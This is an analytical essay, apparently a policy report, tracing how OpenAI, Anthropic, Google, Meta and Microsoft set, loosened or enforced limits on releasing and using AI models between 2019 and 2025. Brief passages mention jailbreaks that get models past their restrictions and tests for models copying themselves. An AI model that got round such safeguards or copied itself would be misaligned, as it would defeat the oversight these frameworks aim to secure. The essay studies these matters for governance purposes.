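The other main complaint was that withholding models harmed research. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts within 24 hours of getting it, and could have done this much earlier if OpenAI had released the full model at once. Independent researchers also struggle to evaluate a model they don't have. OpenAI did share the larger versions with selected partners, but partners who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish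 unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access.

Defenders of the decision emphasised that it gave people time to prepare. Howard compared it to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others get ready before publishing the details. He was still undecided about GPT-2, because a price of $100,000 would not deter a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign but would keep the model from many people who might defend against one.

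The defenders also hoped to establish a norm. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that researchers had to consider a model's possible misuses before releasing it. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

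In 2024 Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, said that all the misuses on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less damage than he had expected. He thought OpenAI should have run more experiments to support its warnings. He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. This explanation fits the Brown students, who published partly to show that it could be done. It fits NVIDIA less well, because the chip maker, which trained a version more than five times the size of GPT-2 in the summer of 2019, had good commercial reasons to show what its hardware could do.

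### GPT-3: apply first, then ask again before launch

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-3, much more tightly from the start. It never published the model, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. From June 2020 it ran GPT-3 on its own servers, and customers had to apply for access. They sent text to the model and received text back through an API, an interface that lets one program use another.

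OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. Sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the model but could not recall a published one. Safety and revenue both favoured keeping GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers, so the decision is weak evidence of which mattered more.

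Customers also needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product built on GPT-3. OpenAI asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the customer would handle misuse. It was most wary of tools that turned any prompt into large amounts of text. A customer could make such a tool safer by having a person check the output, filtering it, or limiting its length or topics. OpenAI cut off uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation.

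By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT‑3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). On November 18, 2021, the company ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it supported. OpenAI (2021) attributed this change to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. An OpenAI employee told Axios (*OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open*, 2021) that the company had found a "really, really low" rate of misuse.

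The review lasted about another year. According to the change log in OpenAI's usage policies, in October 2022 the company stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It would monitor for violations instead.

Some of this loosening followed from experience. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles. When it tried longer answers with a few customers, it found that the cap had little effect on violations, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, many for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI did not publish figures on these incidents, so outsiders could not check whether its monitoring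 had improved enough to replace the review.

OpenAI had also not set a test in advance for lifting the access limit. In 2020 it had written only of wanting to "broaden access over time". On a strict reading, the limit was withdrawn, though that seems harsh for something OpenAI had always described as a beta.

Competition probably played some part. In August 2021, AI21 Labs had given any developer access to a model similar in size to GPT-3. But nobody published a comparable model for download until more than two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3, so OpenAI was under less pressure than it had been with GPT-2.

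Critics objected that the API served business at the expense of science. An essay in Reboot, a technology magazine, argued that researchers could see only the model's most likely predictions, which blocked fundamental research while helping OpenAI become the leading brand in the field.

### DALL·E 2: rivals open first

DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, went through the same process faster. In April 2022 OpenAI gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and later began adding 1,000 people a week. On July 20 it started inviting a million people from the waiting list, charging for extra images and allowing commercial use. Before that, it had improved its filters and blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

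OpenAI ended the waiting list for DALL·E in late September. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes this to better safety systems, which the company had built by learning from real use. As with GPT-3, OpenAI had not specified beforehand how good those systems needed to be.

By then, anyone could get a similar product elsewhere. Midjourney had opened its image generator in mid-July, and Stability AI had made its own, Stable Diffusion, open source, according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022). Stability AI had also planned a staged release, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the company began offering hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). People could then run it on their own computers and remove any filters.

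OpenAI did not mention these rivals when it ended the waiting list. But that same week, on October 1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email became public through a lawsuit and is quoted in Willison (2026). It concerns a different model, so it cannot prove why OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 when it did, but it shows that the company's leadership weighed competition when deciding what to release, even though its public explanations that autumn were about safety.

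### ChatGPT opens on its first day

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free chatbot, without a waiting list. Three years earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that people with no technical skill could misuse an easy public interface for generating text, and called this a "substantial threat". ChatGPT was such an interface, though OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some requests and could close accounts. Competition is a weaker explanation for this launch than for DALL·E 2, because Google had shown its comparable system, LaMDA, only to limited groups of testers.

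| System | Announced or first opened to outsiders | Open to anyone in supported countries | Wait | Could people download it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | Yes |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | November 2021 | 17 months | No |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | 5 months | No |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | November 2022 | None | No |

After GPT-2, OpenAI became stricter about letting people download its main models and, from 2021, more relaxed about who could use them. The two changes are connected because a company that runs a model itself can let anyone use it and revoke their access later. In 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing models for download (quoted in Willison, 2025), though he added that not all his colleagues agreed.

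OpenAI had relaxed its limits less than the shrinking wait suggests. ChatGPT was built on a model closely related to ones developers could already use. GPT-4, a much stronger model, had finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI was still testing it when ChatGPT came out. When the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, developers had to join a waiting list again, and in 2026 several companies went back to vetting the first users of their strongest models.

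## 2023–2024: Companies promise not to deploy past certain capabilities without safeguards

Google's list in 2018 and the police bans in 2020 ruled out particular uses. That approach works less well for a general-purpose model, because a chatbot that helps a student with virology may also help someone who wants to spread a disease, and its developer often can't tell the two users apart. From 2023, developers turned to capability-conditional limits, which hold a model back only if it has certain dangerous abilities and lacks matching safeguards. These limits were supposed to become stricter as capabilities grew, whereas earlier limits had tended to become harder to keep.

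### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made that July. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, share what they learned about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

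A company could do all of this and still release any model it liked. The public reporting commitment comes closest to a scope commitment, because it requires companies to state each model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", but it doesn't require them to enforce what they state.

The July text compares new models with "the current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a company releases its next model. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares new models with the most advanced model the company itself had produced.

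These baselines diverge as models improve. Suppose that in July 2023 company A has the best model in the industry, which scores 100 on some overall measure of capability, and company B's best model scores 60. The companies then release four models in the order shown.

| Release | Above the July 2023 frontier (100)? | Above the frontier on release day? | Above the company's own best? |
|---|---|---|---|
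| B's new model, 80 | No | No | Yes |
| A's new model, 130 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's next model, 120 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A's cheaper model, 125 | Yes | No | No |

If the frontier stays fixed at July 2023, the commitments cover more models every year, until they apply to almost everything a leading company releases. If the frontier moves, they cover only models that set a new record, and B can reach 120 without ever being required to test a model. Under the September baseline, they cover each advance that B makes, even while B is behind. But they leave out A's cheaper model, even though it is far more capable than anything on sale when the companies signed.

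The September wording has another gap because it refers to the best model a company has "produced", whereas the July examples refer to released models. Taken literally, the September wording would let a company that keeps a stronger model in-house release a weaker one outside the commitments, even if the public has never had access to a comparable model.

Neither text specifies how to measure which model is "overall more powerful". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a think tank, pointed out that the scope set in July excludes systems no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently also systems narrower than GPT-4. A specialised model for designing proteins could be dangerous and still fall outside that scope.

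### Did the companies do what they promised?

In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that after a year, most companies had technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but not jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

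The 30-indicator study by Wang and colleagues was much more thorough. It used only material the sixteen companies had published themselves by December 31, 2024. (Apple had become the sixteenth signatory that July.) Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with a mean of 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The September group had slightly less time, but Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely due to the commitments suiting how the first seven already worked. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the promise changed what a company did.

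| What the researchers looked for | Companies with adequate public evidence |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Reports inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 (not Apple) |
| Reports appropriate uses | 12 of 16 (not Adobe, Apple, Inflection or OpenAI) |
| Tests for every risk the commitments name | 2 of 16 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

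The two indicators on uses are the most relevant to deployment limits. Adobe earned its point for inappropriate uses because its user guidelines list many prohibited uses, and it would have earned the point even if it had never enforced the guidelines. The near-perfect result therefore shows that almost every company had published some restrictions, but not that customers respected them.

The average for weight security is very low, at 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its detailed results. The figures apparently differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero in the first and full marks in the second.

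A company could score low without having broken a promise, because only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish evidence of what they had done. A company might have stayed silent for security reasons, or because it had no right to disclose information it had shared with a government. The researchers could also have missed documents, since companies often remove them or make them hard to find.

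A company's silence is stronger evidence that it hasn't complied if companies that comply usually publish the fact. Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies have a programme to detect insider threats, and that 15 of those 50 describe it publicly. Of the 85 silent companies, 35 have a programme, so a company's silence lowers the estimated chance that it has one only from 50% to 41%. If 45 of the 50 described their programme, only 5 of the 55 silent companies, or 9%, would have one. Silence about weight security is probably closer to the first case, and silence about something that would make good advertising is closer to the second.

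Missing reports on a model's uses are more serious, because companies had promised to publish them. But a missing report is a breach only if the promise covered that model, and the researchers scored each company's flagship model without trying to determine whether it was covered.

High scores need the same caution. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to mark AI-made audio and images, partly because those without models that generate either, including Anthropic, automatically got full marks.

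### A frontier safety framework, step by step

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which test results determine whether the company may continue training or deploying a model. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic put its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning it might give some information useful for a weapon but was too unreliable to be much help. The main promises concerned ASL-3.

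A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also reaches the threshold if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that indicate an early ability to copy itself. Anthropic counted anything the model could do after further training, as long as that training cost less than 1% of the original, because someone who stole the model could probably remove its refusals within that budget.

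Anthropic measured the added risk against what people could do with search engines and textbooks, and explicitly excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. If it had included them, a rival's dangerous release would have made Anthropic's own model look harmless. If the White House's July baseline is read as a frontier that moves as new models are released, a rival's release could take a model out of scope in the same way.

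Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without improved training methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

Suppose warning signs appear at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. A test at 99 units would find no warning signs, and the next test would come at 396. Anthropic could continue training while it ran that test, until effective compute had grown by about another half and was close to 600. The sixfold margin was only a target, and Anthropic later dropped it because the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise margin.

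Anthropic specified separate safeguards for training and deployment. Before training an ASL-3 model, it had to make theft of the weights unlikely for criminals and terrorists and expensive for governments. Before deploying one, it had to have world-class experts try and fail to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. It also had to use automated misuse detection and keep users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days.

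In practice, these requirements limited access to ASL-3 models. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might be unable to pass the expert tests if anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. The company allowed for giving a small group of vetted researchers access to abilities that it withheld from everyone else, such as biology skills useful for studying cancer.

If a test gave a warning and the security measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. Its next step depended on what it found.

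- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, amend the policy and carry on.
- If the model really was close to ASL-3, training stayed paused until the security measures were in place.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic had to lock down the weights, and its executives had to consider deleting them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic had to stop supplying it to new customers while it looked for serious risks.

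Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would reduce B, the yearly gain from dropping the limit in the rule given earlier. But Anthropic itself ran the tests and decided whether they had been too cautious. Its board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up. Anthropic also had to publish the change before acting on it, so outsiders would have seen a change that suited the company, though they could not have blocked it.

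### The 2024 version relies more on judgment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), rewritten that October, required the company to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This was stricter than the earlier version because inconclusive results now counted against release.

Other changes gave Anthropic more flexibility. It could now wait up to six months between rounds of testing existing models, rather than three, and it no longer had to specify its tests in advance. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This reasoning is plausible, but without tests specified in advance, outsiders have no pass mark to compare with a published result. They must instead assess an argument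 that the chief executive and one other officer have accepted.

Anthropic also changed the thresholds. An early ability to work autonomously would now lead to more testing rather than to ASL-3 safeguards. The 2023 threshold had covered catastrophic misuse of any kind, including cyberattacks. The new version had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for automating AI research. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as something to investigate and said it would consider, but did not commit to, restricted access or phased release for models with advanced hacking skills.

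Anthropic also planned what to do if safeguards were not ready in time. It could use a substitute that was quicker to put in place and gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one.

### OpenAI scores the risk that remains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rates models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. In the weapons category, a "medium" model helps experts make a known threat, while a "high" model helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, do the same.

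OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. It could therefore deploy a model with a "high" ability if safeguards reduced the risk to medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the company would run its tests at least every time effective compute doubled, whereas Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase.

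Anthropic's difficult judgment was whether a model was dangerous without its safeguards, after which it applied a list of requirements. OpenAI had to judge the model and its safeguards together, and it left open which safeguards to use. This let OpenAI adopt better safeguards as soon as someone invented them, but its limit depended entirely on whether its testers could find the jailbreaks that an attacker would find.

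Google DeepMind followed with an even looser framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the framework did not specify which safeguards applied at each capability level, so the company would decide case by case.

These systems work only if a test can delay a launch. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, through internal testing in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

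Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given up a launch under its framework in this period. Anthropic still had all its models at ASL-2 in October 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview was rated medium for its ability to help experts plan biological threats, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI could deploy. OpenAI (2025) still described this rule as current in February 2025 and replaced the framework later that year. Both companies seem to have kept their limits through 2024, but doing so had required little of them beyond testing.

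### The Seoul commitments spread the idea

Governments helped turn these frameworks into an industry norm. Six companies set out safety policies for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The following May, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government had arranged with South Korea. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42, from the United Arab Emirates.

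Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't reduce the risks enough. The White House commitments had included no such promise. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
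| Threshold | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | "High" risk in any of four categories | Each company sets its own |
| Condition for deployment | Experts fail to get catastrophic help, and other listed safeguards are in place | Risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Risk stays below the company's threshold |
| Condition for further development | Security for the next level is in place | Risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | Risk stays below the company's threshold |

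The companies also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, so failing to publish one was itself a breach. In December 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Nine of those ten included conditions for halting deployment. By METR's count, then, seven of the sixteen companies still hadn't published such conditions, the central part of what they had agreed to, ten months after the deadline.

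### The escape clause

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start, but at first it covered only an "extreme emergency". Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would have to consult governments first, and it would make its case to the public as far as possible.

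The 2024 version moves the exception to a footnote and makes it much broader.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct matters | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state | Any other developer at the frontier |
| What has to happen | Imminent global catastrophe is likely unless someone stops it | The developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world |
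| Why Anthropic may loosen its safeguards | AI would help to defend against the threat | Anthropic would add only a little to the existing risk |
| What Anthropic must do | Consult governments first, and explain itself publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, and press the US government to regulate |

An ordinary competitor could trigger the 2024 clause, even before releasing anything, because being "on track to imminently pass" a threshold is enough. Anthropic itself would judge whether the competitor was on track, probably with little knowledge of its unreleased models or safeguards. Anthropic left the broader exception out of the document's change log, which covers only "the most notable changes".

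The clause has a reasonable defence. If a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, withholding it protects few people, and a company that states its exception in advance is more honest than one that breaks an absolute promise. The clause also required Anthropic to admit the danger and lobby for rules that would bind its rivals too. If Anthropic ever used the clause as written, the limit would count as widened on its stated condition.

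In 2023 Anthropic warned of a "race to the bottom" if developers excused their own risks by pointing to other companies' models. Its 2024 policy still excludes those models from the threshold, which compares a model's help with the online resources of 2023, but allows Anthropic to consider them when deciding which safeguards to apply. If several developers adopt such a clause, each can cite another's lapse to justify its own.

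The exception also becomes easier to invoke as more companies reach the frontier. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance in a given year of passing a threshold without adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is 27% with three rivals and 65% with ten. The spread of capabilities to more developers could thus weaken even a limit that Anthropic had designed to tighten as models improved. Anthropic kept revising these terms, and by July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

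## 2024–2025: Bans on military and surveillance use are narrowed, dropped or enforced

While developers were writing conditions about dangerous capabilities, some loosened their older, simpler rules about military customers. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each allowed some defence or intelligence work that their published rules had excluded. OpenAI deleted a ban during a general rewrite of its rules, Anthropic wrote exceptions into contracts, Meta waived licence restrictions for certain governments, and Google replaced a list of exclusions with a test that weighs benefits against risks. But in September 2025, Microsoft enforced an old rule and Anthropic tightened one of its own.

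### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. It no longer mentioned the military, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that week. On a plain reading, the change allowed a defence ministry to use OpenAI's services only for paperwork, which the old rule had prohibited.

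OpenAI did not announce the deletion. Its change log entry for that day describes an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", so readers could not have learned from the log that OpenAI had removed a ban.

OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. OpenAI later gave a more specific reason in a statement quoted by Verdict. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and it was "not clear" whether the old ban on military use allowed this. This is a good argument against the old wording, since few people who worry about AI in warfare would object to repairing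 a power station's software, but OpenAI could have exempted defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, objected that the new policy emphasised legality over safety. She pointed out that much of warfare is lawful and that language models make errors that could kill civilians. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected OpenAI to support military operations while denying any involvement with weapons. She thought this would be disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

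The old ban may have been weaker in practice than on paper. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by the time it deleted the ban, US military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

Defence business followed within the year. In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) said that two internal teams would review each possible national security project against the company's policies and values. It suggested logistics, translation and studying civilian harm as suitable work. It also argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that countries that share democratic values should understand how AI can protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent conflict.

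Six weeks later OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and autonomous systems, to help protect American soldiers from drone attacks. Some employees doubted that the technology could be limited to that purpose, according to internal messages described in The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company emphasised that its models could transform the department's administrative work, but the Pentagon's description, quoted by The Washington Times, referred to "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

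OpenAI had never named a condition for ending its ban on military use, so it withdrew the ban. It kept the ban on weapons in its policy but appears to have reinterpreted it. Software that helps soldiers defeat an incoming drone is arguably part of a weapon, and the main reason to think otherwise was that the system was defensive. By July 2026 OpenAI had rejected a categorical line between offence and defence, because people can describe the same operation as either. Its principles also allowed for some work on targeting, if humans kept appropriate judgment over the use of force.

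### Anthropic makes exceptions for selected agencies

In June 2024 Anthropic began offering two of its Claude models to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* disclosed that the company had written "contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for selected agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering human trafficking or covert influence campaigns. They could also use it for early warning of military action, which Anthropic hoped would leave time for diplomacy. The bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking still applied.

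Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic announced its change and named the newly permitted activity. The rule still applied to everyone else, so the outcome is "excepted". But Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis only as an example, so its contracts may contain other exceptions.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers before granting an agency an exception: whether the model suits the job, what the law allows the agency to do, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. The agency must also be willing to keep talking to Anthropic about how it uses the model. By March 2026, the page listed domestic surveillance among the uses that remained banned.

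Anthropic's exceptions also covered only models at ASL-2, the level below its stricter safeguards. A model capable enough to require those safeguards would therefore fall outside the exceptions until Anthropic decided otherwise. This condition was still on the page in March 2026. None of the other three companies announced an exception that would narrow as its models improved. However, the condition applies only "at this time", so Anthropic can remove it whenever it likes, and the public cannot see which models each agency uses.

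In November 2024 Anthropic joined Palantir to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Suchman's objection applies too, because an army can use intelligence analysis to choose whom to attack. Anthropic was stricter about domestic surveillance. In September 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that its policy was frustrating law enforcement agencies.

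### Meta waives its licence for the United States and its allies

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them, but the Llama licence prohibited military use. On November 4, 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. This set aside the ban, which Clegg did not mention.

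Oracle was using Llama for routine work, summarising aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could make repairs faster. Scale AI, a defence contractor, was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is hard to distinguish from the military use the licence prohibited.

Clegg argued that some open model would become a global standard, embedded in manufacturing, finance and commerce, whether or not the United States took part. China was investing heavily to make that standard Chinese. He thought wide use of Llama by the American government would help an American standard win, and that open-source software had served the US military well for decades. Meta also argued that a government could run Llama on its own secure computers and train it further on secret data without sending anything to a supplier.

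That advantage for the customer also means Meta can't see what the customer does. Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for using it ethically and lawfully. Those countries would also control how it is used.

A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an older version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence. Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was spending so much on its own AI. In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) wrote that the announcement was probably not a response to the report, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days. But he believed Meta was partly motivated by the sort of reaction the report provoked in Washington, where one senior congressman cited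 it as a reason for export controls on AI.

ChatBIT also showed that a licence can do little to control how a model is used once it is public. The ban hadn't stopped the Chinese researchers, while American contractors with lawyers had good reason to obey it. Meta could therefore argue that the ban held back only the American side, which Meta wanted to help. An opponent of all military use would reply that the ban had been unenforceable from the start and that Meta chose to publish the weights anyway.

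In ten months, the exception grew from one country to ten. Meta soon added Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and in September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). It set no limit on further expansion and said it would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government". By then Meta was also working with Anduril on wearable devices for soldiers.

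### Google replaces its exclusions with a balancing test

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the section of its AI Principles called "Applications we will not pursue". The same day, Google's *Responsible AI*, a post by executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, announced new principles under headings such as "Bold Innovation" but did not mention the deleted promises. When the news agency AFP asked about the promises, a spokesperson referred it to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

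Google's 2025 policy dropped the specific exclusions of weapons and surveillance but reused much of the old policy. Google would now judge each project by whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, a test that in 2018 had been only an exception to one of the four exclusions. It kept a reference to international law and human rights, and would still consider whether a customer wanted custom work or ordinary software. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence in place of the exclusions.

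An employee who objected to building a missile guidance system could cite a sentence in Google's old list that ruled it out. The new test requires the employee to show that the risks are too large compared with the benefits. Google published no scale for weighing the two, and managers who believe the missile will deter a war can reasonably disagree.

Manyika and Hassabis wrote that AI had changed from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and standards bodies had published their own AI frameworks since 2018, so companies no longer had to invent all the rules themselves. The executives also believed that democracies should win the competition between countries for leadership in AI, and that companies sharing democratic values should help protect people and support national security. The strongest argument for their position is that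 an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself, and that a refusal by Google would not restrain less democratic states.

*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, replied that Google had replaced clear commitments with vague ones just as armies were using AI in bombing campaigns. EPIC wanted Google to keep its promises. Google cited the spread of general-purpose AI, which explains why a company might struggle to keep ordinary software away from an army, but not why it should drop a promise about designing weapons. Google's post also refers to frameworks from the G7 and others, but doesn't identify anything in them that replaces the deleted exclusions.

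A year after dropping the exclusions, Google (2026) attributed the change to its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", an explanation too general to test.

### Microsoft enforces a rule it already had

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing an archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, the unit began storing the calls there in 2022, after concluding that its own computers could not hold those of a whole population. The archive was in the Netherlands and held as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, and people inside the unit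 had a motto for the project, "A million calls an hour". Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

According to Fortune, the Associated Press had earlier reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds, but Unit 8200's archive was on Microsoft's own servers.

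After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. Microsoft's standard terms of service already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft did not read the unit's files, because it also promises customers privacy. The investigators instead used Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the story, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

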